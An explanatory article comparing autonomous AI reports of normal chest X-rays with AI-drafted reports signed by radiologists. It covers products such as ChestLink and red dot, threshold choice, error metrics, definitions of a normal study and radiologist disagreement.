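# AI reporting of chest X-rays: autonomous reports of normal studies versus drafts signed by a radiologist

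## What is the choice between autonomous reports and drafts for sign-off?

A chest X-ray is a flat greyscale image that doctors use to examine the airways, the lungs and their lining (the pleura), the heart, the chest wall and the mediastinum, the compartment between the lungs. It is the most common imaging test in medicine. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 7 million a year in England, about 2.2 million of them from primary care. General practitioners request them for a persistent cough, emergency doctors for shortness of breath, and ward teams to confirm that a feeding tube has reached the stomach. A chest X-ray is often the first test that people with lung cancer have.

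Normally a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in imaging, reads each image and writes a report. Artificial intelligence (AI) can take over part of this work in two ways. In autonomous reporting, the AI issues the final report and no clinician looks at the image to report on it. The company Oxipit sells one such product, ChestLink, which has European certification and reports only on studies that it scores as confidently normal. In drafting for sign-off, the AI writes report text for any study, normal or not, but the text has no clinical standing until a radiologist reviews and signs it.

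### The report and the signature

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) suggests that a report start with the details of the patient and the examination, followed by the relevant clinical information, the findings, a comparison with earlier images, and anything that limits what the image can show. The report then gives an "impression", the radiologist's conclusion, with a diagnosis where possible and advice on further tests. For a normal chest X-ray, all this may take only a line or two.

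Even a one-line report does more than describe the image. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *The diagnostic radiology life cycle* (2025), includes advice on future management in its definition of a report, and that advice depends on the patient. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may still need a CT scan after a normal chest X-ray.

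The main reader of a report is the referrer, the clinician who asked for the test and has to act on the result. Many patients now read their reports too. Hospital systems use various words for a report that has become available to these readers (completed, verified, authorised, signed off), and the UK's Royal College of Radiologists recommends "completed" for all of them. The 2018 edition of the college's *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* made the person who signs a report accountable for it. The current edition (2025) extends this principle to AI, so a named human author should review, verify and approve anything the AI has contributed, and is responsible for the final report.

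Countries differ on who may sign a report. British hospitals delegate some reporting to specially trained radiographers, whereas the American College of Radiology holds that only physicians should interpret images. Below, "radiologist" means anyone entitled to sign.

### Two studies, three routes

Two hypothetical patients have each had a cough for three weeks. One is a 34-year-old woman whose chest X-ray is normal. The other is a 66-year-old smoker whose X-ray shows a small nodule half hidden behind the heart.

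In ordinary reporting, both studies go through the same steps. The referrer sends a request, staff check that the examination is justified, and a radiographer takes the image and sends it to the hospital's archive, where it joins a worklist. A radiologist later opens it next to any older images, dictates a report, proofreads it and signs. The wait can be long. Kumar, Patel, Robert and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, cite NHS statistics in which hospitals reported only 22% to 26% of chest X-rays on the day of the test. The woman's report eventually reads "no abnormality". The man's describes the nodule and recommends a CT scan if the radiologist sees the nodule, but radiologists can miss nodules too.

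Autonomous reporting adds a sorting step before the worklist. The AI scores each study for how likely it is to be abnormal and compares the score with an operating threshold, which separates the studies it clears from those it passes to a radiologist. If the woman's study scores below the threshold, it counts as a high-confidence normal, and her doctor can have a final report within minutes. If something harmless, such as a skin fold, pushes her score above the threshold, a radiologist reads the image as before. Oxipit expects that in most of the studies ChestLink passes on, the radiologist will confirm that the patient is healthy.

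The man's score determines whether a radiologist reads his X-ray. If it is above the threshold, his study takes the ordinary route, with a somewhat shorter queue ahead of it. If it is below, a normal report goes to his general practitioner and no radiologist opens the image. An error might still be caught, because the workflow that Nash and colleagues propose lets the referring clinician ask for a radiologist's review, and in emergency departments the treating doctor often looks at the image anyway. Without such a request, no step in the route sends his study to a radiologist.

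With drafts for sign-off, both studies stay on the worklist and a radiologist opens both, but a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, has already drafted a report for each. The hospital workflow in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (2026) needs little equipment. The image goes over the local network to a separate computer, the draft comes back, and the radiologist pastes it into the reporting system for editing. These steps take about three seconds. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025) compares the radiologist's role to that of a senior doctor who verifies and edits a trainee's report.

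The woman's draft reads "normal", and the radiologist looks at the image, agrees and signs. This saves dictation but doesn't necessarily save time spent looking. If the man's draft omits the nodule, the radiologist has the image on the screen and can add the missing finding. Whether that happens depends on how carefully the radiologist looks when a fluent normal report is already there. The specific worry with drafts is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own reading would have been different and right.

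### Arrangements that resemble autonomy

People often confuse autonomous reporting with several other uses of AI that sort chest X-rays or label them "normal" without replacing a human reading.

One option is to move X-rays that are likely normal down the reading queue. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI model on 63,083 adult chest X-rays at five NHS sites. It was a silent trial: they recorded the model's output, but nobody used it in care. They concluded that hospitals could "deprioritize" nearly a fifth of the studies. A radiologist would still read every image, but some of them later. If the AI missed a nodule, the patient would face a delay, which can matter.

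Some software flags urgent cases for earlier reading instead of reporting normal ones. The US regulation for this software, as reproduced by FindLaw, rules out autonomy by stating that the device "does not remove cases from a reading queue" and that the standard of care remains the default for all cases. Under the *Product Classification* of the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, the software may give no information from its image analysis beyond triage and notification, so it cannot supply report text. One cleared product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, flags a suspected collapsed lung or fluid around the lung so that someone reads the image sooner. Its clearance summary, republished by Innolitics, says clinicians should not base decisions on its results alone.

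Woznitza and colleagues tested flagging in LungIMPACT, a randomised trial that switched AI prioritisation on or off by the day across 93,326 chest X-rays from primary care. Prioritisation cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both arms, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis hardly differed (44 days against 46, well within chance). The researchers think this was probably because hospitals lacked the capacity to report immediately and arrange the next steps. Faster autonomous reports would also help patients only if hospital staff could act on them.

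The third arrangement, the preliminary report, is the easiest to mistake for one of the two main routes. Hospitals used preliminary reports long before AI, mostly in emergencies. A junior doctor writes a provisional report, which the referrer can act on, and a senior later confirms or corrects it. The American College of Radiology asks for such reports to be clearly labelled, and for the referrer to be told promptly if the final version differs in a way that matters. A draft for sign-off has less standing, because only the radiologist sees it before signing. Oxipit says its ChestLink software first analyses old images at each hospital, then issues preliminary reports, and only then reports alone. These preliminary reports may look exactly like autonomous ones, but hospital and company staff are still checking them.

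Sources use the words "autonomous" and "triage" in different ways, which makes the choice harder to understand. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) uses "autonomous triage" for software that separates normal from abnormal images without direct radiologist involvement, but under US regulation a triage device leaves every case in the queue. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026) refers to "autonomous AI preliminary reports", where "autonomous" can only mean that the AI wrote the text unaided. It is more useful to classify a product by whether a radiologist reads the image before the report becomes final.

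### Counting the errors

Four ratios describe how well a system sorts normal from abnormal studies. By convention, "positive" means abnormal, so a false negative is an abnormal study that the AI called normal, and a false positive is a normal study that it flagged as suspicious. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | AI passes to a radiologist | AI calls normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly abnormal | 297 | 3 | 300 |
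| Truly normal | 420 | 280 | 700 |
| Total | 717 | 283 | 1,000 |

- Sensitivity is the share of abnormal studies that the AI catches: 297 of 300, or 99%.
- Specificity is the share of normal studies that it recognises as normal: 280 of 700, or 40%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of suspicious calls that are right: 297 of 717, or 41%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of normal calls that are right: 280 of 283, or 98.9%.

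The autonomous reporting rate here is 28.3% of all studies. The three misses are 0.3% of all studies examined and 1.1% of those cleared (1 minus the negative predictive value). The 0.3% figure describes the service as a whole, but a patient holding an AI-issued normal report would want to know the 1.1% figure.

A trial's reported error rate can vary widely depending on the denominator and what counts as a miss. Storey and colleagues found a negative predictive value of 94%, so about 6% of the 12,422 studies that the AI called normal were abnormal according to the reference standard, the verdict the trial took as true. Some of these discrepancies arose because software had mislabelled the radiologists' reports. After removing 412 such labelling errors and sending the discrepant cases to expert reviewers, they counted 31 clinically significant misses, which is 0.25% of the studies the AI called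 normal, or 0.05% of all studies, the figure in their abstract.

Predictive values also depend on how common disease is. If only 100 of the 1,000 patients had an abnormal study, the invented system, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would miss 1 and correctly clear 360. Its negative predictive value would rise to 99.7% although the software had not improved. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026) reports a real AI with a negative predictive value of 99.7% for collapsed lung, in a sample where 4 of 346 patients had one and the AI found three of the four. A program that reported "no collapsed lung" every time would have had a negative predictive value of 98.8%. The proportion of abnormal studies differs a great deal between settings. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification* cites proportions from 1% to 20%, mainly in the context of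 screening, while the figures of Storey and colleagues imply nearly half in their NHS hospitals. A negative predictive value from one setting should therefore not be applied to another without stating the prevalence behind it.

### Where each route is exposed

With most diagnostic tests, a false positive may send a healthy person for a scan or a biopsy. When a system can only clear studies, a false positive goes to a radiologist who would have read the study anyway, so the 420 in the table represent only work that the system failed to save. The 3 false negatives are more serious because they leave the hospital as normal reports. Developers can therefore reasonably set the threshold for very high sensitivity and accept poor specificity. Nash and colleagues, for example, cite studies with sensitivity above 99% and specificity between 28% and 67%.

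False positives can still do some harm, however. If the radiologist can see that the AI flagged an image, the flag may influence the reading and lead to needless tests, as Nash and colleagues warn. Woznitza and colleagues add a "cry wolf" effect, in which readers who face too many false flags stop trusting the software. In both cases, though, a radiologist has the image open and can overrule the software.

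LungIMPACT gives some idea of how the two routes would divide the same patients. Of the 558 people diagnosed with lung cancer, the radiologist's report and the AI result were both abnormal in 450 and both normal in 33. In 22, only the radiologist reported an abnormality. These patients were diagnosed after a median of 50 days. Autonomous reporting would put this group at risk, because no radiologist would read their X-rays. The count is not an estimate of a miss rate, because the trial's software was not set up to report alone and "abnormal" covered any finding, not only the cancer. In the other 53, only the AI result was abnormal, and the median time to diagnosis was 106 days. AI help for the radiologist ought to benefit these patients, but AI was available in both arms of the trial and radiologists still reported their X-rays as normal.

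Autonomous reporting covers only a narrow class of studies, and no radiologist checks the reports. Its safety depends on how few abnormal studies fall below the threshold for being reported as normal. Drafting covers every study, and a radiologist checks each draft. Judging its safety therefore requires evidence of how radiologists handle drafts, especially wrong ones, as well as how accurate the drafts are.

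Radiologists disagree about which option is better. Klenske (2025) reported a debate on the question at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. Warren Gefter called fully autonomous reading of all chest X-rays "a pipe dream for the foreseeable future" and preferred to have AI draft reports for radiologists. Saurabh Jha wanted full automation, which goes much further than automating reports of normal studies, and asked what AI is for if a radiologist must check every image. His question is hard for supporters of drafting to answer, because a radiologist who studies each image as closely as before saves only the dictation. Looking less closely would save more time, but the radiologist would then be signing reports without having examined the images as carefully as a signature implies.

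## How does a system that reports normal chest X-rays alone work?

Software that reports only normal studies can be much simpler than software that drafts reports on all studies. It can attach the same short "no abnormality" text to every study it clears, so it needs no vision-language model. The hard part is choosing which studies to clear.

### From image to report

The system first needs a suitable image. Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts*, describe red dot, a product of the British company behold.ai. All of them worked for the company or held stock in it. Their study covered frontal X-rays that general practitioners had requested for adults, whether the beam passed through the chest from back to front (the standard view) or from front to back (common for patients who cannot stand). It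 excluded side views and images that also showed the abdomen. Software can usually read the patient's age and the view from the data stored with the image.

Image quality is harder to check. An X-ray that cuts off the bottom corners of the lungs may look normal because any disease there is outside the frame. The radiologists who checked red dot's results counted inadequate images as abnormal, and 9 of the 36 images that red dot had wrongly classed as normal were inadequate. Four cut off the bottom corners of the lungs, three cut off the tops, and in two the patient was rotated.

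Red dot then gives the X-ray a single score between 0 (normal) and 1 (abnormal) by averaging the outputs of several neural networks. Each network was trained on about 150,000 X-rays that radiologists had labelled with 45 kinds of abnormality. In training, X-rays with none of these labels counted as normal.

ChestLink also starts from a list. According to the newsletter article *AI Enters the Radiology Department*, it uses an older Oxipit product, ChestEye, to look for 75 abnormalities and writes a report only if it finds none. Oxipit claims that this list covers 90% of the pathologies hospital staff see from day to day. A list can omit important findings. The Turkish product hChestXR, described in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, returns "No Findings" when none of eight targets scores above 50 out of 100. An enlarged heart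 is not among the eight, so an image whose only abnormality is an enlarged heart could come back as "No Findings".

A system that scores several abnormalities has to combine the scores to decide whether an X-ray is normal. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* used Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, which scores ten abnormalities from 0 to 100 but has no score for "normal". The researchers calculated one by subtracting the highest of the ten scores from 100, and counted the image as normal if the result was above a threshold.

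The choice of rule can change which patients are cleared. Suppose that the 66-year-old smoker's hidden nodule scores 30 and the other nine abnormalities score 2 each, while the 34-year-old woman's healthy image scores 5 on all ten. By the highest score, his image looks more suspicious (30 against 5), but by the average, it looks slightly more normal (4.8 against 5). Taking the highest score therefore seems safer, but a single noisy output can then prevent a healthy patient's study from being cleared. Nikitin, Plaksin and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of the methods of operation of the artificial intelligence system*, compared several rules at very high sensitivity and got the best results from averaging the outputs of network branches trained to detect pathology. Averaging can work well when the branches all estimate much the same thing, because their errors partly cancel out, but it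 is riskier when each output covers a different disease.

If the combined score falls on the normal side of the threshold, the software releases its report. Red dot returned results to the hospital in 7.1 seconds on average. All other studies stay on the radiologist's worklist, and Oxipit can add a preliminary report, a priority label or a heatmap (a coloured overlay marking suspicious areas) if the hospital wants them. A hospital could therefore use autonomous reports for some studies and AI assistance for the rest.

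The radiologist who reads the remaining studies has information that the software lacks. Red dot processes only the pixels of the current image, and Lunit's product does not use earlier X-rays. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* gives this missing context as one reason for limiting ChestLink to normal studies. The other is that radiologists often disagree about what they see on an X-ray, so ChestLink handles only images that any radiologist would call normal.

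### Setting the threshold

Developers set the threshold for very high sensitivity because a miss does more harm than a false alarm when software reports alone. This means the system clears fewer normal studies, because the scores of healthy and ill patients overlap. An old scar or a shallow breath can raise a healthy patient's score, while a faint nodule may barely raise an ill patient's.

The table below takes the invented hospital from the previous section, with 300 abnormal and 700 normal studies, and applies three thresholds.

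| Threshold | Abnormal studies cleared by mistake | Sensitivity | Normal studies cleared | Autonomous reporting rate (all studies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 99.7% | 120 | 12.1% |
| 0.10 | 3 | 99.0% | 280 | 28.3% |
| 0.20 | 15 | 95.0% | 480 | 49.5% |

Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.10 lets the system report 160 more normal studies alone and adds 2 misses, or one for every 80 of those studies. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.20 adds another 200 normal studies and 12 misses, or one for every 17. Misses rise faster at higher thresholds because abnormal studies are more common in that range.

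In a Danish test, ChestLink's strict threshold left most normal X-rays for a radiologist to read. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that the researchers used 1,529 X-rays from hospitals in the Copenhagen region, with two thoracic radiologists as the reference standard and a third to settle disagreements. According to the counts in the review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, ChestLink caught 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal studies but cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, or 28%. It also wrongly cleared the 10 abnormal studies it missed, so it cleared 130 in all, or 8.5% of the total. The review gives 28% as the share of all X-rays that ChestLink sorted alone, which overstates that share more than threefold. The review also includes an Indian system that cleared 99.8% of about a million studies but caught only two-thirds of the abnormal ones.

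Oxipit's own figures also need careful reading, because they are percentages of different totals. Fischer (2022), in *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink*, reports the company's claim that ChestLink can automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting, depending on the type of institution. In an account of a 2024 conference, Oxipit instead claims that it can automate up to 40% of normal studies, which is a smaller share of the work. Automating 40% of normal studies would remove 32% of all studies in a primary care clinic where 80% of X-rays are normal, and 11% in the Danish sample, where 28% were normal.

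Some manufacturers fix the threshold, as Hevi AI does for hChestXR, and others adjust it for each hospital. Before red dot went live, behold.ai chose a threshold for each of two NHS trusts from a local sample of about 1,000 X-rays. Local adjustment makes sense because patients and equipment vary, and these two trusts alone used machines from five manufacturers. But 1,000 X-rays is a small sample for setting a threshold. If 500 of them are abnormal, a sensitivity of 99% allows five misses, so the five or six lowest-scoring abnormal X-rays determine the threshold.

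Smith and colleagues also show that a threshold can be set to meet a workload target. Red dot cleared different shares of X-rays at the two trusts in live use, so the researchers later reset both thresholds for their analysis to clear exactly 20% at each trust. This makes the trusts easier to compare, but the published error rate is for a setting that at least one trust did not use.

### How a hospital introduces ChestLink

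Oxipit recommends introducing ChestLink in three stages. In the first, Oxipit runs it on the hospital's own archive, perhaps a couple of years of chest X-rays and their reports, to estimate how many studies it could clear there. Staff review the potential misses one by one. Because the old reports are the reference standard, an X-ray counts as correctly cleared if the original radiologist and ChestLink both missed a nodule on it.

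The second stage uses live cases, and Oxipit describes it in two ways. On its product page, Oxipit says ChestLink works "in the background" while the radiologist reports as usual, and both teams then examine any mismatches. In its explanation of autonomous reporting, it says the software produces preliminary reports that hospital and company staff monitor. The difference matters because a radiologist's agreement is independent evidence that the AI was right only if the radiologist has not seen its result. Agreement after reading a preliminary "normal" report may partly reflect automation bias.

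In the third stage, ChestLink reports X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, without a radiologist. A dashboard lists every case it has reported, and periodic audits continue. But routine comparison with a radiologist's report ends for those studies, so the hospital has to arrange another way to find errors.

### From certificate to clinical use

Oxipit was founded in Lithuania in 2017, and its ChestEye product received European certification for preliminary reports in 2019. HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement* says that ChestLink then spent more than a year in supervised pilots and processed over 500,000 images. In March 2022, ChestLink received its CE mark, which allows sale in the European market, in risk class IIb. Oxipit announced the certification in April and expected the first clinical deployments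 in early 2023.

Sectra (2026), a Swedish supplier of imaging software that already offered ChestLink in its online marketplace, agreed in March 2026 to buy Oxipit, with part of the price depending on commercial and regulatory milestones. It completed the purchase on 15 April. On 18 November, Sectra announced that it would demonstrate autonomous and semi-autonomous chest X-ray analysis at RSNA 2026, the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. It also said it planned to seek FDA clearance for "selected applications", but did not name ChestLink as one of them.

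ChestLink is certified and on sale, so hospitals can in principle use it autonomously. Practice can lag far behind, as it has at two hospital organisations that have worked with ChestLink.

Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands began working with Oxipit in 2018. Oxipit says in a case study that they first aimed to automate whole chest X-ray reports, but this proved premature because the software could not take in enough of the clinical context. They turned to the simpler task of separating normal from abnormal studies. Oxipit reports that in tests on about 20,000 X-rays, ChestLink could clear 15% to 20% of studies as normal, with a sensitivity of 99.9%.

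Leiden takes 80 to 100 chest X-rays a day and spends three to four minutes on each, so clearing that share without any reading would save 36 to 80 minutes a day. According to the case study, Dutch law and the EU's AI Act require a physician to validate the result before it reaches the patient or the referrer, so the hospital has not moved to autonomous reporting and cannot yet save all of that time. It is studying whether radiographers or physician assistants could do a first check of the cleared studies. It is also modelling a slightly lower sensitivity, which could clear many more studies.

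Vestre Viken, a hospital trust in Norway, began a supervised pilot more recently. Oxipit (2025) announced in June that ChestLink would write preliminary reports on normal X-rays there for radiologists to review. Line Tveiten, who leads the implementation, said the trust's "future goal" was to use it without that review once the trust had documented ChestLink's safety well.

No hospital can be confirmed as using ChestLink today without a radiologist's review. Sectra says the product allows this "initially in Europe", and Sectra's *Q&A* (2026) mentions autonomous handling "in selected cases", but neither statement names a site. A hospital may be doing this without publicity, but four years after certification, a company selling autonomous reporting would have good reason to name a customer that uses it.

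### What NHS trusts did with red dot

Red dot went live in Somerset in December 2022 and in Calderdale and Huddersfield in March 2023. Smith and colleagues write that it issued a "fully authorised" report on each X-ray it classed as normal with high confidence, and so removed these studies from the radiologists' workload. But a radiologist outside the trust still checked every image that red dot had called normal, so the workflow was less autonomous than this description suggests. The checks took place on average 3 hours and 50 minutes after the hospital submitted the image, and 99.3% were complete within 24 hours. One radiologist did 84% of them.

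The trusts' own staff may well have saved time, but outside radiologists did the reading instead. In the six weeks of the study, with the threshold reset to clear 20% of X-rays, 930 of 4,654 counted as high-confidence normals. The outside radiologists disagreed with 36 of these results and judged none of the 36 clinically significant. Smith and colleagues call the checks "an important means" of catching the software's errors. If general practitioners received the AI's report before the check, patients briefly had an autonomous report that a radiologist would later review. In practice this was supervised use, so the study provides little evidence about what would happen without the checks.

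British hospitals are also unlikely to have dropped the check since then, at least lawfully. Nash and colleagues wrote in 2026 that UK radiation rules require a human to sign the report and therefore prohibit autonomous reporting. AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* gives no British example of autonomous reporting either. The London radiologist it quotes, Shah Islam, described paid contracts with companies that read scans remotely and use AI to prevent or reduce reporting discrepancies.

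### Moscow

The strongest claim to routine autonomous reporting comes from Moscow. In a statement republished by India Education Diary (*Moscow Outpatient Departments to Implement AI X-ray Interpretation*), Mayor Sergey Sobyanin said that from May 2024 AI would analyse X-rays in the city's outpatient clinics "without doctor involvement". The clinics take about two million chest X-rays and fluorographies (simpler chest images used for mass screening) a year, mostly from people without symptoms. HealthManagement (2026) describes a running system in which the AI sorts each chest X-ray as "normal" or "abnormal". Normal reports go straight into the electronic record, where the doctor and the patient can read them, and a radiologist reports the abnormal X-rays within 24 hours.

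If this account is right, Moscow's system meets the definition of autonomous reporting and operates on a large scale. Vasilev's *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* covers 575,549 screening examinations, of which three AI products sorted 54.8% as normal. But Vasilev works at the city's centre for diagnostics and telemedicine, the HealthManagement article is favourable to the project, and no independent account confirms that radiologists have stopped looking at the normal images.

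In a paper published in 2025, Vasilev concluded that the "next phase" should update the regulations and make autonomous use legitimate. This adds to the doubt, because it is an odd recommendation if the city had been using AI this way since the previous May. The mayor's decree may have covered Moscow alone while national rules still required a doctor, or the study may have ended before the decree. Moscow is therefore the most likely place where patients receive AI reports that no radiologist has reviewed, but the evidence comes from the people who run the programme or support it.

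## What counts as a normal chest X-ray?

Doctors have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. Nash and colleagues point out that a normal image for a healthy young adult may look quite different from one for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease. The definition used affects both how many studies an AI can clear and how many of its reports count as misses.

### Four definitions

The strictest definition requires an image with no abnormal findings, not even long-standing changes or harmless variations in anatomy. Plesner, Müller and colleagues used this definition in the Danish test of ChestLink, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*. They graded findings as critical, other remarkable or unremarkable, and counted an X-ray with any of these as abnormal. That left 28% as normal.

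A looser definition also counts an X-ray as normal if its only findings are minor ones on a list that researchers draw up in advance. The same Danish group used this definition in a later study, which RSNA summarised in *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), and 730 of 1,961 X-rays (37%) qualified as normal.

Another approach is to ask whether any finding calls for action. *Using AI to Identify Chest Radiographs with No Actionable Disease* (Mansoor, Schmuecking and colleagues, 2023) lists the findings an X-ray can show in each region of the chest and classes each one as actionable or not. By these criteria, 71% of 14,057 outpatient X-rays from the north-eastern United States showed no actionable disease. The "actionable" group is broader than its name suggests, because it includes some findings that the researchers considered noteworthy but neither urgent nor significant,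 such as slight stable scarring. Siemens Healthineers, which developed the software, funded the study and employed most of the researchers.

For a patient with a known condition, the referrer may only want to know whether anything has changed since the last X-ray. Software that processes only the current image can't detect such changes. "No change" is also a poor definition of normal, since a tumour can look the same on two X-rays taken a month apart.

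The percentages above come from different groups of patients, so they don't isolate the effect of the definition of normal. The Dutch study *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* makes it possible to isolate that effect, because three radiologists graded the same 1,670 X-rays on a five-step scale from normal to critical. At a cautious threshold, the AI classified 314 of them as normal.

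| Definition of normal | X-rays that qualify | Misses among the 314 cleared | Miss rate per cleared study |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding at all | 479 (29%) | 60 | 19.1% |
| Clinically irrelevant findings allowed | 811 (49%) | 15 | 4.8% |
| All findings allowed except urgent and critical ones | 1,150 (69%) | 4 | 1.3% |

The software, the threshold and the patients are the same in every row, yet the miss rate falls by a factor of 15 and the number of X-rays that could in principle be reported without a radiologist more than doubles.

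The Danish test shows the same effect. Nine of ChestLink's ten misses were X-rays the panel had graded as abnormal but unremarkable. The examples in RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023) include an extra rib near the neck, small bony spurs on the spine and a thin strip of collapsed lung. The original radiologists had also reported these X-rays as normal. Under the group's later definition, ChestLink would probably have had one miss instead of ten.

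### Four patients

An X-ray with a quite ordinary finding can be normal under one definition and abnormal under another, as two more studies help to show. Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings*, tested ChestLink on primary care X-rays from the Finnish city of Oulu and took the purpose of a chest X-ray in that setting to be ruling out treatable disease. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, studied people attending health screening in South Korea and counted only findings related to the lungs.

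An old, healed rib fracture, for example, makes an X-ray abnormal under the strict definition. The Finnish radiologists classed such fractures as insignificant and the Korean researchers did not count them, but the Dutch radiologists considered them clinically relevant. The fracture itself needs no treatment, although a doctor who suspects brittle bones or violence at home would want to know about it.

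An enlarged heart is harder to classify. If the referrer already knows about it and is treating the cause, the finding requires no new action. If nobody knew, it may be the first sign of heart failure. The image can look the same in both cases, so there is good reason for software without the patient's history to pass the study to a radiologist. The Korean study ignored enlarged hearts, while the Dutch radiologists considered them clinically relevant. In Finland, slightly enlarged hearts accounted for four of the nine misses that remained after expert review.

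Surgery leaves changes that are abnormal but expected. The Dutch radiologists treated wires in the breastbone as irrelevant, and Mansoor and colleagues classed surgical clips as non-actionable. Kim and colleagues, however, counted the removal of a lung as a positive finding, though an inactive one. Nash and colleagues stress that a report on a patient who has had an operation must separate expected or stable changes from those that need urgent treatment. The distinction can depend on what the surgeon did and when. After the removal of a lung, for example, fluid normally fills the empty space and looks white on the X-ray, but a similar white area in another patient could be a dangerous collection of fluid.

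An 85-year-old may have a calcified aorta and a worn spine. Few people of that age have a normal X-ray under the strict definition, and although many do under the looser ones, the software may still not clear them. In the American study, the AI cleared 37% of the non-actionable X-rays of patients aged 18 to 25, but only 11% of those of patients over 86. A hospital can't fix this just by adopting a broader definition, because the software's scores also have to separate harmless changes from disease. For the later Danish study, the manufacturer recalculated the AI's overall score as the highest of the scaled scores for 85 "remarkable" findings.

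None of these cases is unusual, and each would be easier to judge with an earlier X-ray for comparison. One of the four urgent misses in the Dutch study was a small nodule that earlier and later CT scans identified as a harmless lymph node. Two of the three radiologists, who had the original report but not the earlier images, graded it as urgent. The AI's "normal" report would not have harmed this patient, but that was luck, because the AI had no earlier images either.

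### Who decides which X-rays are normal

After choosing a definition, researchers need a reference standard. The easiest method is to use software to read the old reports. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* describes a simple version for a hospital whose normal reports always have four paragraphs, on the chest wall, pleura, lungs and mediastinum. The researchers compared the wording with templates for normal descriptions. This is fast, but the resulting labels contain the original radiologist's errors as well as the software's.

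The Finnish study shows how much correcting such labels can matter. Oxipit supplied both ChestLink and the software that read the reports, and one of the researchers worked for the company. The text software classed 4,451 of 9,579 reports as normal. ChestLink cleared 1,701 X-rays, including 202 whose reports the text software had classed as abnormal. In 46 of those, the text software had misread the report. Two radiologists looked at the other 156 images and decided that 147 showed nothing significant. These corrections raised the number of X-rays labelled normal from 4,451 to 4,644 and left nine misses. The miss rate per cleared study fell from 11.9% to 0.5%, although ChestLink's output had not changed.

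Correcting the misread reports was clearly right, since those were not ChestLink's errors. The second reading is more questionable because it was one-sided. The radiologists did not re-read another 4,926 X-rays with abnormal reports, because ChestLink had flagged them too. Some of these probably also showed only a healed fracture. If one in ten did, there would be about 490 more normal X-rays, and the share of normal X-rays that ChestLink cleared would drop from 36% to 33%. The Dutch researchers similarly argued that reviewing only the disagreements biased the result.

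Two other choices favoured the software. ChestLink could not yet analyse side views, so the researchers classed any finding visible only on a side view as insignificant. In the 1,499 cases where ChestLink and the original report both classed the X-ray as normal, the researchers checked the wording of every report but looked again at only eight images, so they would have missed most errors common to both.

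### How often radiologists disagree

A panel of radiologists who read every image avoids most of these problems, but panels also disagree. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, 2021) gave 1,100 chest X-rays from Indian hospitals to two separate panels of three American-certified radiologists and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no reliability.

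| Finding | Two individual radiologists | Two panels, majority vote | Two panels, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs (at least moderate) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

The researchers had deliberately included many abnormal images, and alpha gives extra weight to agreement on rare findings, so the low values don't mean the radiologists disagreed about most patients. Even for findings with an alpha near 0.3, the radiologists gave the same answer more than 70% of the time. But nodules, which matter a great deal for an AI that clears X-rays, had the lowest agreement between individual radiologists.

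Radiologists disagreed for different reasons depending on the finding. They often overlooked subtle fractures but accepted them once a colleague pointed them out, which is why discussion helped. With enlarged hearts, they disagreed about how large a heart had to be to count as enlarged. Both problems affected nodules, and radiologists could also interpret the same spot differently. The panels did not always agree after discussion, and on one X-ray they reached opposite conclusions about a collapsed lung.

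Discussion also increased the number of positive findings for every abnormality except fluid in the lungs, by 8% to 66% in one panel. An AI would therefore probably have more misses when judged against a panel that discusses the X-rays than against one that only votes.

Radiologists may find it harder to agree on whether an X-ray is abnormal than on a narrower question. In *Deep learning, computer-aided radiography reading for tuberculosis*, two radiologists read 60 X-rays at an Indian hospital. They agreed closely on whether an X-ray was suspicious for tuberculosis, with a kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Their kappa for whether it was abnormal was only 0.45, though with so few images the true value could lie anywhere from 0.12 to 0.78.

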